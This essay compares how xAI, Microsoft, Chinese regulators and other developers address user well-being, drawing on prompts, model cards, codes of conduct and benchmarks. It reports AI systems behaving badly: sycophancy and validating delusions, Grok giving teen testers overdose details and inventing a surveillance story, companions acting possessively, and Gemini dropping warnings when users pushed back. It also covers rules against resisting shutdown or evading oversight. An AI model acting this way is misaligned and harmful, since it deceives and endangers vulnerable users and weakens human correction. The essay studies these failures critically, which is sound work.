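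The fullest available text of Grok's safety rules is the unofficial December 2025 copy posted by a GitHub user called pre63. Parts of it match xAI's own descriptions. xAI confirms in its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) that it places a fixed text before other instructions to remind the model of its safety policy, at least for developers who build on Grok. xAI has also confirmed that it instructs its models not to deceive or deliberately mislead users, and the copy contains almost the same words.

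Under these rules, Grok refuses only when a request shows clear intent to do something on a list of twelve forbidden activities. The list covers child sexual abuse, violent crime, terrorism, hacking, illegal weapons and drugs, and attacks on infrastructure. For a general question about one of these subjects, such as how to hack a website, Grok should give a high-level answer without practical details. It can write stories about almost all of these subjects. xAI also tells it to assume good intent and not to make worst-case assumptions without evidence.

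Many people benefit from this. A novelist can research a poisoning, and a small shopkeeper can learn how phishing works, without having to prove they are harmless. Most users are honest, and treating everyone as a suspect is unfair to them.

But good intent does not reliably show that a user is safe. Someone who asks which common medicines are most dangerous in overdose may be a parent deciding what to lock away or a person planning suicide. Neither means to hurt anyone else, so a test for malice does not distinguish between them.

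xAI also tells Grok to "treat users as adults" and not to moralise or lecture when they ask something edgy. It has good reasons to do so. Lectures from software are irritating, they rarely change anyone's mind, and they can put people off asking for information that would keep them safer. A drug user who expects a sermon may not ask which combinations are dangerous.

The rule against lecturing leaves some room for concern. It applies to edgy requests, which a job application is not, and a brief remark about lack of sleep is hardly a lecture. Anthropic also rules out paternalism, but its constitution balances that rule with instructions about the user's long-term flourishing. Grok's prompt has no such instructions to balance its rule, so it discourages the model from voicing concern without giving it a reason to do so.

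In a separate line, xAI tells Grok not to enforce any content policies beyond those listed. Dieting is not on the list, so if Grok followed this literally, it could not decline to write a 400-calorie diet for a woman who had just described the symptoms of anorexia. Grok's training may lead it to decline anyway, but the line still makes the list's omissions more significant, because it instructs Grok not to fill the gaps with its own judgement.

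Treating all users as adults is also inaccurate. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* reports that xAI's terms allow users from age 13, with a parent's permission until 18. A 14-year-old has a weaker claim than an adult to have their choices respected.

### What the prompts leave out

The twelve forbidden activities do not include suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, all of which Google names in its guidelines for Gemini. The rule on drugs covers making and distributing them but not taking them. The December copy also has no clause about a user in distress, a user who has become dependent on Grok, or anyone's long-term interests.

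The same is true of a later text, a Grok 4.2 prompt dated 17 February 2026 in elifuzz's collection of extracted prompts. It repeats the confirmed line about independent analysis, which makes it more credible, but xAI has not confirmed the rest. If the text is genuine, xAI substantially rewrote the prompt that winter and added nothing on any of the three subjects.

The February text does include a short statement about values. It describes Grok as a "humanist" that follows no single ethical framework, and traces its curiosity, truth-seeking and love of humanity to one imperative, to understand the universe. When a user asks about values, Grok should do its best to present the different perspectives without favouring any of them.

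This is the closest the known prompts come to a position on well-being, and here they decline to take one. If the woman with the free Saturday evening asked Grok whether friendship matters more than pleasure, it would lay out the arguments and leave her to decide. That seems a reasonable policy for a debate about ethics, but it is less useful when Grok has to decide how to treat a lonely user who has not raised a question of values. Love of humanity, which the text derives from curiosity about the universe, gives the model little guidance in a private conversation with one person.

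Under xAI's prompts, Grok may help people decide whom to vote for based on their own values and interests, whereas Google at one time wanted Gemini to decline such questions. This treats the user's values as the standard, as a desire theory would. Grok should also be truthful about what it can do and promise nothing that it can't deliver. That rule would have prevented Meta's "Big sis Billie" from inviting Thongbue Wongbandue to meet at a New York apartment, which a chatbot can't do.

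The prompt may omit some subjects, such as self-harm, because another part of xAI's system handles them. xAI's Grok 4.1 model card (2025) lists self-harm among the requests that the company blocks with input filters, which check messages separately from the model's instructions.

Such filters suit requests for methods. They help much less when a person writes that nothing seems worth doing, because the message contains no request to reject, and the person needs a good reply more than a refusal. Like Google's list of forbidden outputs, they also miss emotional dependence.

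xAI could also have covered these subjects in its instructions to the people who produce its training data. Those instructions are not public. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a Stanford University research centre that scores developers on disclosure, gives the company no points on that question.

### The usage policy and the risk framework

Elsewhere, xAI has mentioned harm to the user directly. Its Acceptable Use Policy (2025), which took effect that January and has since been replaced, prohibited customers from using the service to "critically harm" human life, "yours or anyone else's".

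The policy is an odd form of protection, though, because it binds the user and not Grok. A person who asked for help with suicide would have broken the contract, and xAI could have responded by acting against their account, up to cutting off their access to the chatbot through suspension or termination. The word "critically" also sets a high bar, so the clause would not have covered months of isolation or a ruinous gambling habit.

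The policy is more informative about xAI's reasons. xAI said it aimed to "maximize your control" over use of the service, within the limits of law, responsibility and safety for humanity. Users were free to use it as they saw fit, provided they used it to be "a good human", acted safely, obeyed the law and harmed nobody. xAI therefore had a view about how users should behave towards others, but it wrote nothing about what would make their own lives go well except that they should have control.

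xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, updated in December 2025, sets out how the company manages serious risks. xAI (2025) describes its most basic safeguard as training and instructing models to decline requests that show clear intent to commit crimes posing a risk of severe harm "to others". Unlike the earlier usage policy, this definition does not include the user's own life.

It would be unfair to make much of those two words, because xAI wrote the framework partly to comply with a California law on catastrophic risk. The law defines this as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The framework covers dangers such as bioweapons and runaway AI, so one would not expect it to include a policy on loneliness. The wording is still relevant because xAI calls this its basic refusal policy and says that it enforces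 the policy partly through system prompts. The prompt's list of crimes seems to follow the same definition, which would explain why it omits harm to oneself.

The framework does deal with two faults that can hurt users, deception and sycophancy. xAI treats both as signs that people might lose control of AI, and notes that sycophancy may come from optimising directly for human preferences. Gabriel and colleagues made a similar point in the 2024 Google DeepMind paper, but they were concerned about the person being flattered, while xAI, at least in this document, is concerned mainly that a flattering model is harder to control.

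xAI's release standards were also loose. It would deploy a model if its dishonesty rate was below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. It set no threshold for sycophancy, though it planned to add other thresholds.

xAI offers Grok's presence on X as a further safeguard, because the public can see what the model posts there and complain. Public scrutiny of this kind did expose the "white genocide" replies within days. It can't expose what a companion tells someone in a private chat. xAI acknowledges in the same document that the private nature of most AI use limits what reports from outsiders can achieve.

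### What xAI measures

The tests xAI chooses to run are another source of evidence. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that was standard in the industry, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI's later model cards give results for several kinds of behaviour that affect users.

In November 2025 xAI promoted Grok 4.1 partly on its emotional intelligence. It showed the model's reply to a person who missed their cat so much that it hurt, and reported a score on EQ-Bench, which has 45 role-play scenarios, most of them three turns long. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged the replies. The company evidently wanted Grok to respond well to grief, but three turns are too few to show whether the comfort helps the person over a month, or whether they stop calling family because Grok is easier to reach.

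The Decoder noticed that as Grok became more empathetic it also became much more sycophantic, and suggested that the first change might have caused the second. With one model and many simultaneous changes to its training, the figures can't establish that. The next model, Grok 4.20, did better on two of the three measures in xAI's cards:

| How often the model… | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
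| changes its answer when a user suggests a wrong one | 7% | 19–23% | 3–4% |
| gives substantially different answers to users with opposite beliefs | 36% | not given | 35–38% |
| validates a user's delusions | 4% | 8% | 2% |

The ranges cover different modes of the same model. For the second row, xAI added contrasting opinions to real conversations, for example that aliens are or are not real. The lack of progress in that row matters for users' well-being because people who bring Grok a grievance against a brother or a theory about their boss are also stating beliefs that can't be checked in a textbook.

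The last row concerns the danger in the Gavalas case. xAI links the improvement to its training against sycophancy. It classed the result under loss of control, alongside sabotage. The Grok 4.20 model card has no section on mental health.

That changed within months, when SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (July 2026) included tests on mental health and self-harm. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes them in more detail. The company tests whether Grok refuses to assist with self-harm while supporting the user, both in single prompts and in longer conversations. A model fails if it refuses without directing the person to help, or if it does not recognise a message that only implies a crisis.

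These criteria are better than anything in the known prompts. A bare refusal would satisfy a rule against harmful output, so a company that counts it as a failure is also considering what happens to the person afterwards. Grok 4.6 failed 0.84% of the time by the card's measure, compared with 0.50% for Grok 4.5. SpaceXAI does not give the number of conversations, so the small rise may be due to chance.

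The tests still concern crises. The Grok 4.6 card does not cover emotional dependence or companions, and its sycophancy test checks only whether the model abandons a correct answer. The card belongs at the level of wording that protects against named harms, one of the three levels.

The card also applies to a model that few lonely people were using at the time, because SpaceXAI first released Grok 4.6 to developers and office workers and planned to bring it to the consumer apps later. The company listed engineering, creative work, scientific research, security and AI research, but not companionship, as the legitimate uses it wanted to preserve. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (September 2026) described the new model as better at conversation and as having the company's "best-calibrated safeguards to date". Calibration here means refusing the right requests, so it does not address how Grok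 should treat people whose requests are all acceptable.

### The exposed character prompts

In August 2025 Grok's website exposed the prompts behind several of its characters, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. The characters included Ani, a romantic companion in the style of a Japanese cartoon, as well as a doctor, a therapist and a conspiracy theorist.

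Each prompt gives Grok a role. The conspiracy theorist, for instance, has a wild voice, spends long hours on fringe websites and sincerely believes theories that most people would consider insane. 404 Media reports that xAI told this character to convince users of ideas such as the claim that a secret cabal controls the world. The character should also "keep the human engaged" by asking follow-up questions when appropriate.

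This conflicts with the main prompt's commitment to truth. One defence is that a user who picks a conspiracy theorist from a menu knows that the character is an act. That is probably true of most users, who may enjoy a few minutes with the character. The defence is weaker for somebody who already half believes in the cabal, because Grok can answer that person's individual doubts and, by 404 Media's description, the prompt instructs it to persuade.

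The therapist character raises a different problem because it attracts the people Grok's main prompt does not mention. A human therapist has to notice when a client is in danger, keep some emotional distance and work towards the day when the client no longer needs treatment, and the word "therapist" leads users to expect the same from the character. If the character's own prompt did not include these duties, Grok's known general instructions would not have supplied them.

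With Ani, xAI is selling the relationship itself. A desire theorist or a hedonist may see nothing wrong with giving a flirtatious cartoon girlfriend to a user who wants one for an evening. But Manzini, Gabriel and their co-authors had advised developers not to design assistants that encourage emotional dependence, and that advice obviously applies to a romantic partner who is always available. Common Sense Media later found explicit erotic role play with "game-like mechanics" in the companions.

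Another Grok 4 prompt in elifuzz's collection suggests how xAI might rank the layers of instructions. A short set of core policies on crime, attempts to trick the model, and sexual or offensive content outranks everything else. The model must follow any further instructions that do not violate these policies, "even if they are unintuitive". If xAI's characters worked under rules like these, the core policies would not have stopped the writer of a companion's prompt from making the character jealous, needy or upset whenever the user tried to leave. Any protection would have had to come from the character's own instructions or from training.

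As far as the record shows, xAI's policy of openness never covered those instructions. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 inventory of the repository includes no companions or therapist. Babuschkin's reason for publishing applies more strongly to these characters than to a search assistant, because a person who confides in Ani every night has more at stake in knowing what xAI has instructed the character to do.

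### Respect for choice or indifference

xAI's silence about the user's good could express respect. On this reading, the company thinks that adults should run their own lives, including the parts that others consider foolish, and that an assistant serves them best by telling the truth and doing what they ask. This is a substantive view about a person's good. It implies that someone is usually better off with a life they chose than with a more sensible one that a chatbot steered them into. The stated aim of maximising users' control supports this reading, as do the rules against lecturing and deceiving them.

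Alternatively, xAI may have no view on user well-being because it has not thought much about it or does not consider it the company's problem. This explanation fits well with xAI's definition of basic refusals in terms of harm to others. It also fits well with xAI's stated reasons for the design, which all concern other things, such as transparency, legitimate uses or avoiding needless refusals.

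The two readings lead to different expectations about dependence. A company that valued free choice would have a non-paternalistic reason to avoid creating dependence, because dependent users are no longer free to leave. It could let adults have whatever companion they liked and still forbid the companion to plead with them to stay. The known prompts contain no such rule. The instruction to keep people engaged is weak evidence against the free-choice reading, although asking follow-up questions is also ordinary good manners.

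By mid-2026, xAI had trained Grok not to validate delusions and was testing whether it directed people in crisis to help. xAI counted an unhelpful refusal as a failure, which a company indifferent to its users would have had little reason to do, except as a defence against lawsuits. xAI is better described as leaving adults to judge their own good until they are in acute danger. That is close to Google's position, but xAI keeps the exceptions in filters and tests rather than listing them in public guidelines as Google does.

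However, respect for adult choice can't explain how xAI treats its younger users. Someone who believes adults should be free to make their own mistakes needn't believe the same of a 13-year-old, and usually doesn't. A developer with a considered view of autonomy would have had to decide at what age it begins, but the known prompts mention age only in connection with sexual content.

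## Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Chinese developers

xAI wanted to give each user as much control over Grok as law and safety allowed. Microsoft also puts control at the centre of its rules, but it is mainly concerned with whether people can correct an AI system or switch it off. On 14 September 2026 it opened a six-week public consultation on a draft, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for the MAI models that it develops in-house. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026).

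### The draft code

Microsoft starts from the premise that "people matter more than AI", in a passage that the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes. It adds that the purpose of technology is to advance human civilisation and "accelerate human flourishing". Flourishing is close to well-being, but here it refers to humanity as a whole, and a model could help humanity flourish without benefiting a particular user.

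Microsoft's strictest rules are red lines that neither users nor business customers can override. *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, malicious deepfakes and attempts to evade human oversight. Most of these rules protect the public rather than the user. The models also must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people.

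Microsoft's code sets out a chain of command below its red lines. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, explains that the code comes first, the policies of "operators" (businesses or people who build on Microsoft's models) second, and users' preferences third. The "you" in the title refers to the operator.

The ranking determines whose instructions prevail, not whose interests matter most. A hospital puts drug laws above its own rules, and its own rules above a patient's wishes, but all three can still serve the patient. An operator, however, may have other aims. If the owner of a companion app instructs the model to keep people talking, and a user asks it to end their chats at midnight, the operator's instruction would prevail unless the code itself gave priority to the user's request.

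Gibson's summary mentions neither emotional dependence nor companionship. This is only weak evidence that the code omits them, because a short news article for business readers has to leave out most of a long document. Her summary does include a rule that models must stay within the bounds operators set and not expand their goals. In a service for writing job applications, this rule might discourage the model from mentioning the applicant's late nights. But such a remark is hardly a new goal, and the operator could ask the model to make it.

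Other clauses benefit users more clearly. According to Hennis, autonomous work must have an agreed stopping point, and the model may not continue past it without new authorisation. The model should have no more access to a system than it needs, and must show people any lasting operation before it runs. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their photo library would welcome these protections, whatever their idea of a good life. Microsoft wants a model to fail at a task if it could finish only by meaningfully violating the code.

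Microsoft was not using the draft code in training when it published it, so the draft doesn't yet explain how any model behaves. The company called the code a north star, not a guarantee of present performance, and planned a revised version for the end of 2026 to guide development from 2027. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, so the protection people get in Microsoft products could depend on which model answers them.

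### Control as a safety measure or as part of a good life

Microsoft could value human control because it prevents disasters, or because running one's own life is part of living well. Its other statements mostly support the first reading. Two days after the draft appeared, Suleyman (2026) argued in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* that AI systems must remain tools that follow instructions "if humanity is to flourish". This makes control a condition of flourishing, but not necessarily a part of it.

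His title refers to the welfare of AI models. Suleyman objects to Anthropic's constitution because it tells Claude that its moral status is uncertain. He fears that a model trained this way will act as if it were entitled to rights. He predicts a shock to society's ethical and political frameworks, but considers it more important that such a model would be harder to control. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI also treats control and benefit as separate aims, since it hopes to keep humanity in control "while at the same time" speeding up work on global problems.

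The second reading has some merit. Autonomy is one of the needs in self-determination theory, and some objective lists include it. If a machine arranged a person's life well but ignored their refusals, that person would have lost something valuable. But the code gives the power to shut a model down to "authorised people", who may be an operator's engineers and not the user. The company behind Replika had full control of its companions, and it upset users by using that control to remove some of the companions' features.

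A chatbot that always shuts down on command also does little to help a person who is emotionally dependent on it, because they can't bring themselves to switch it off. They would gain more from a chatbot that does not plead with them to stay, or that sometimes suggests calling a friend.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a guide for product designers, comes closer to treating control as part of the user's good. It asks designers to make sure that users can steer an AI system towards their own goals and correct it when it departs from them. This gives control to the user and makes the user's goals the standard, as a desire theory of well-being does. The guide also tells designers to prevent overreliance, by which it means blind trust in the AI's output rather than a need for its company.

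### Emotional harm in Microsoft's other texts

Suleyman has addressed dependence more directly than the published accounts of the code. In August 2025 he warned that treating AI as if it could become conscious would "exacerbate delusions" and create more problems of dependence, according to Jackson (2025), in *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*. His warning is based on users' welfare, and Jonathan Gavalas's belief that Gemini was a conscious prisoner closely fits the kind of delusion he described.

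He has also rejected erotic chatbots. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Says No to 'Sexy Chatbots'* reports that Suleyman called the trend "very dangerous" days after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow explicit conversations with verified adults. Altman said his principle was to treat adults like adults, which xAI also tells Grok to do. Suleyman evidently thinks a company shouldn't build something just because adults want it. This is mildly paternalistic at most, because Microsoft's refusal doesn't stop adults from using other companies' erotic chatbots.

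These are an executive's opinions, and a model follows them only if his staff turn them into rules. One sign of such rules is in a note about Copilot, Microsoft's consumer assistant, where the company illustrates what a system prompt does with a line forbidding content that could cause physical, emotional or financial harm. Compared with Google's rule on inaccuracies for Gemini, which names health, safety and finances, the explicit mention of emotional harm is a small addition.

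The example is still part of a list of harms, and its wording is too broad, because honest news often distresses people. Read literally, it would stop Copilot from telling a man that his business plan will lose him his savings, even though he could lose the money if Copilot said nothing.

Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* does state a positive aim for health, which is to design products that "reduce anxiety rather than amplify it", for services that receive tens of millions of health questions a day. Less anxiety is a benefit on a hedonist view, and usually on other views of well-being too, since most people want to worry less. But someone with chest pain may be better off frightened enough to call an ambulance. The aim works only if the model can distinguish useful worry from useless worry, which requires some idea of the person's longer-term interests.

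Microsoft also addresses user well-being outside its draft code. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions policies to manage risks in "sensitive human-AI interactions" and the company's work with teenagers who want healthy interaction with AI.

### Why a usage policy is a poor place for the user's good

Microsoft has another AI code of conduct with a name similar to the draft's, but this one binds customers rather than models. It requires businesses that build on Microsoft's AI services to detect fraudulent users and put strong technical controls on their applications' inputs and outputs. The code applies alongside the company's general terms and acceptable use policy.

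A policy of this kind can forbid conduct, and the company can cut off a customer who breaks it. That works against fraud, but it would make no sense against loneliness, because a clause forbidding users to become dependent on a chatbot would punish the people it was meant to protect. A contract with users also cannot govern the model's reply, which is what matters when someone who has broken no term writes that they have nobody else to talk to.

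Developers can do more through their contracts with businesses. A developer could require every maker of a companion app to test for dependence, or forbid characters that beg users not to leave. Users would then rely on the business to follow these terms and on the developer to check that it did. Contracts suit minimum duties better than a view of what makes a user's life go well, because both sides need to be able to tell when a term has been broken. For example, a ban on characters claiming to be human is workable, but a duty to help each user flourish would lead to long legal disputes.

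Readers can therefore infer very little from a usage policy that does not mention well-being. This comparison does not cover the usage policies or model documents of Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba, so it is not evidence that any of them fails to mention users' well-being.

### Models that anyone can download

Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba release the weights of many of their models. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and write its system prompt. If DeepSeek included an instruction to watch for signs of dependence in its own chat app's system prompt, the instruction would have no effect on a companion app that someone else built from the same weights.

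Microsoft has been both a recipient and a supplier in this arrangement. It trained DeepSeek's R1 model further and released the result as MAI-DS-R1. In its notes on the model, *MAI-DS-R1*, Microsoft recommends that developers add content filters, write careful prompts, monitor use and tell users about the model's limitations. These recommendations are sensible, but developers don't have to follow them.

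Microsoft stopped offering its own hosted version of the model in February 2026, but the files stayed available for download, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. A company that discovers its chatbot is making people dependent can change the prompt the same day if it runs the service itself, but it can't recall weights that people have already copied.

A downloadable model keeps its training wherever it runs, so a developer that wants the model to care about its users everywhere has to train that in. Whoever downloads the model can then train some of it out again. It can also be hard to tell whose values a model carries. A single reply from MAI-DS-R1, for example, may reflect DeepSeek's choices, Microsoft's corrections and a third company's prompt. Microsoft's evaluation did not establish that the extra training had removed every political, cultural or safety bias.

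The draft code doesn't make clear whether someone who downloads one of Microsoft's own models and runs it on a home computer counts as an operator. Hennis reports that Microsoft defines operators as those who use its models through its programming interface, where the company can see and close accounts.

### China's rules on human-like AI

The Chinese government has written rules about emotional dependence. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened draft measures for comment from 27 December 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). The regulator and four other government departments published the final version on 10 April, and the measures took effect on 15 July, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*.

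The draft targeted addiction and other psychological harms from AI companions and chatbots. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, saw it as a significant expansion of Chinese AI policy, which had at first focused on how AI would affect existing controls on internet content. It also noted that the draft's scope was unclear, because it covered products that communicate and think like humans and engage in emotional interaction, which could mean only companion apps or virtually every chatbot.

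The final measures seem somewhat narrower. According to *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction* (Jiang, 2026), they apply to services for the public in China that simulate human personality, thinking and communication to provide "continuous emotional interaction". One sympathetic answer from a search assistant would presumably not count. A general assistant that somebody confides in every night is a harder case, because the company didn't build it for companionship but the user treats it as a companion and experiences the interaction as continuous.

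According to Latham & Watkins, the Chinese authorities identified the risks as emotional dependency, psychological harm and the exploitation of vulnerable users. Emotional dependency is listed as a risk to people in general, whereas Google's published rule against fostering it covers only minors.

The measures are strictest about children. Services may not generate content that could tempt minors into danger, provoke extreme emotions in them or build habits that damage their mental or physical well-being, according to Xinhua's *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026). This is still a list of harms, but the last item covers more than individual replies because habits form over weeks. If providers take the item on extreme emotions literally, they could block an honest and kind reply to a 14-year-old whose grandmother has died because it may make the child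 cry.

### When the state supplies the wording

According to Chen's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026), the measures are meant to support the healthy development of the industry and protect national security, the public interest, and the legitimate rights and interests of citizens and organisations. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) lists users' emotional dependence alongside risks to cybersecurity and information security. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, says the draft aims to ensure that AI "always serves human well-being", though the phrase may be SESEC's own.

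These purposes can conflict. Rahmat Lim & Partners report that the draft barred providers from generating content that endangers national security or involves illegal religious activities, obscenity, gambling or violence. A member of an unregistered church might find comfort in talking about her faith with an AI companion. If the provider cuts those conversations off, she loses something she enjoys and wants, and that perhaps gives her life meaning. The rule may serve the state's idea of public order, but it is hard to find a theory of well-being on which it benefits her.

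Gabriel and colleagues asked who has the authority to write an objective list for everyone. A government has a better claim than a company to set rules for a whole country, and it can make every competitor follow them, so a firm that discourages dependence needn't fear losing users to one that encourages it. But people who dislike a national rule can't avoid it by switching chatbots, as they can with one company's list. The public had about a month to comment on China's draft, compared with six weeks for Microsoft's.

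The law makes Chinese companies' documents less informative about what the companies themselves think. If a companion app adopted a rule against emotional dependence in July 2026, the simplest explanation would be that the law required it. The rule would be better evidence of the company's own view if it was older than the draft measures or went further than the final ones. The absence of a rule is also less informative, because a provider has little reason to repeat the regulator's demands in its own guidelines.

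Compliance can be sincere. Staff who are legally required to look for signs of dependence may come to care about what they find, and some may have wanted such a rule before the regulator did. Readers can't tell from the published wording which of these is true.

The measures also apply only to services offered to the public in China, while the weights of Chinese models are available worldwide. The owner of a companion app built on one of Alibaba's downloadable models and offered only in Brazil has no duties to users under the Chinese rules. How the app treats a lonely person then depends on how Alibaba trained the model and on the owner's prompt.

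## Tests of how the models treat users

If the wording of a company's guidelines affects how its models treat users, models from Google, Meta and xAI should do worse on tests of user welfare than models from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose guidelines cover the subject most fully. In tests from 2025, Grok and Llama mostly did worse, while Gemini's results varied. In the largest test of 2026, Grok did roughly as well as the models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and Gemini did much worse.

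### DarkBench

A dark pattern is a design feature that steers people against their own intentions, usually for profit, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots for such patterns. It gave each of 14 models from five companies the same 660 prompts, meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour. Three of those models, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, then judged the answers.

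Two of the six patterns bear most directly on well-being: sycophancy and "user retention", which means trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially by misrepresenting what a chatbot is. The scores, published in March 2025, show how often each pattern appeared:

| Company | Models tested | User retention | Sycophancy | Average of all six patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 | 41–84% | 1–4% | 30–36% |
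| Google | 3 | 78–91% | 7–16% | 48–56% |
| Meta | 1 | 97% | 24% | 61% |
| Mistral | 2 | 65–93% | 23–32% | 56–59% |
| OpenAI | 4 | 65–95% | 9–26% | 48–61% |

Kran and colleagues noticed that models from the same company tended to have similar average scores, and suggested that the scores might reflect each developer's values and policies. The retention scores fit this suggestion poorly, since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus tried to befriend the user in 84% of its answers and its Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 41%. OpenAI's models also did no better overall than Google's.

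All these models are now old. The test did not include Grok, and it could not cover the private system prompts that companies add to their chat products.

### HumaneBench

HumaneBench comes from Building Humane Technology, which Built In describes as a public benefit corporation founded in 2024. The group tested 15 models in November 2025 under three conditions: their usual settings, an instruction to favour users' well-being, and an instruction to disregard it. Scores ran from −1 to 1.

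All 15 models behaved acceptably by default, according to ForkLog's *GPT-5 passes human well-being test, Grok 4 fails*. GPT-5 had the highest default score and Meta's Llama models the lowest, according to TechCrunch's *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing*. After a simple instruction to ignore people's interests, ten models behaved harmfully, four (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1) still behaved well, and one fell in between. A copy of the TechCrunch article on the forum MalwareTips gives scores as low as −0.94 for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

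HumaneBench tests the same model under different instructions, and it shows that a few words in a prompt can greatly change how a model treats people. However, a company that writes nothing about well-being leaves its model in the default condition, where every model did acceptably. That omission matters more when someone else writes the prompt, such as the owner of a companion app. In November 2025, only some models from Anthropic and OpenAI withstood a hostile instruction.

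Anthropic and OpenAI have the fullest wording on user well-being, but the dates make it hard to credit that wording for their scores. Anthropic published its constitution two months after the test, and OpenAI published its current Model Spec almost a year after the scores. Earlier or internal texts may have helped.

### Tests of crisis response

Google's Gemini did better on the Crisis Assessment and Response Evaluator (CARE), which tested how 22 assistants respond to people in emotional crisis (Koetsier, *Grok*). Of these 2025 models, Gemini and GPT-5 were best at recognising distress and responding supportively, followed by Claude, Llama 4 and DeepSeek. Grok failed 60% of the scenarios, and even the best models failed critically in 20%.

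Gemini therefore did better than Claude, even though Google's public rules contain much less about what is good for the user than Anthropic's. The most likely reason is that a list of harms works better for crises than for other situations. Google's list includes suicide and self-harm, and a model can learn to recognise an explicit statement about either without any wider idea of a good life.

Crises are harder to spot when people only hint at them. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes mPACT, the company Mpathic's test of how chatbots respond to such hints. Licensed clinicians write scenarios with explicit and subtle signs of risk, and trained psychologists then hold long conversations with the chatbot. Mpathic evaluates both helpful and harmful behaviour, including how well the chatbot interprets the signs it detects. Leading AI companies pay Mpathic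 to improve their models, so it knows the subject well but grades some of its own customers.

### Common Sense Media's assessment of Grok

Common Sense Media tested Grok as a product, including its companions. From November 2025 to 22 January 2026, its testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17 on the iPhone app, the website and X. They tried free and paid versions, with and without "Kids Mode", and avoided elaborate tricks that few teenagers would know. They rated the overall risk "Unacceptable", the worst rating on their scale. Their findings are mostly examples of what Grok could do, and don't measure how often it did it.

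The companions used techniques from mobile games. Users raised their relationship level by spending time with a companion and doing things it "likes", and they unlocked clothing for the character by keeping up a streak. The app also sent notifications inviting people back, sometimes to a sexual scenario. Companions acted possessively, compared themselves with users' real friends, and claimed to think about users who were away. When a tester asked one to talk all night, it agreed at once.

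xAI gave users who registered as under 18 only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. In long conversations it began to reply in the voices of the adult companions and with explicit sexual content. Teenagers could also reach the adult companions directly by entering a false birth date in the app, or by using the website, which did not ask their age.

Streaks and relationship levels are features of the app, so a gentler system prompt would not have removed them. A companion could tell a lonely boy to go to bed while the app rewarded him for coming back the next day. Comparing only the instructions for the model leaves out this part of how a company treats its users.

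Grok's answers about health were closer to what its known prompts would predict, since those prompts don't mention eating disorders or self-harm. It praised a very restrictive diet combined with intense exercise and estimated the calories burned. When asked about methods of self-harm, it listed over-the-counter medicines and the effects of an overdose. When a tester described hearing voices, Grok made up a story about government surveillance through "smart drywall". It directed users to help only after the most explicit statements about self-harm.

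The replies from X and xAI in Common Sense Media's report were about a different scandal, Grok's sexualised images of real people, which the companies blamed on users' requests and "adversarial hacking". xAI limited image generation to paying subscribers by 9 January and restricted editing of real people's pictures on 15 January, but testers could still produce revealing images with a free account. Common Sense Media called xAI's response to safety concerns dismissive.

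### Gemini for teenagers and schools

Common Sense Media's *Gemini with Teen Protections* (September 2025) is a similar assessment that rated Gemini "High" risk. Testers held long conversations with Gemini on 13 mental health topics, including depression, eating disorders and psychosis.

In Common Sense Media's tests, Gemini told teenagers that it was a computer and not a friend, and consistently refused to act as a romantic or sexual companion. This matches the protections for minors that Google described the following April. But Gemini also gave teenage accounts specific instructions for getting illegal drugs, which Google's guidelines had forbidden since 2024.

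Gemini usually recognised a mental health problem only when the tester stated it plainly, and it easily dropped its warnings when the tester disagreed. When a tester wrote that other people could hear their thoughts, Gemini explained that this could be a delusion and urged them to see a professional. When the tester replied that nothing was wrong, Gemini apologised for any distress. In another conversation, a tester claimed to have made a tool that could predict the future, and Gemini called it a "unique and profound ability". Google announced in April 2026 that it had trained Gemini not to reinforce false beliefs, so newer versions may do better.

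Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute gave the schools version of Gemini the same rating in January 2026. Torney explains in *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* that this version treated a sixth-grader and a school-leaver alike. Pupils could also easily leave its "Guided Learning" mode, and Gemini would then write a full essay.

The institute rated the AI features in Google Search "Unacceptable". These features include AI Mode, the service in the lawsuit over a 13-year-old girl. They completed all 180 homework assignments in the test and failed in all five categories of severe harm, one of which was missing a risk of suicide. Under Google's rule about following directions, the features should complete an assignment on request, so the homework result may reflect the rule more than a failure to obey it.

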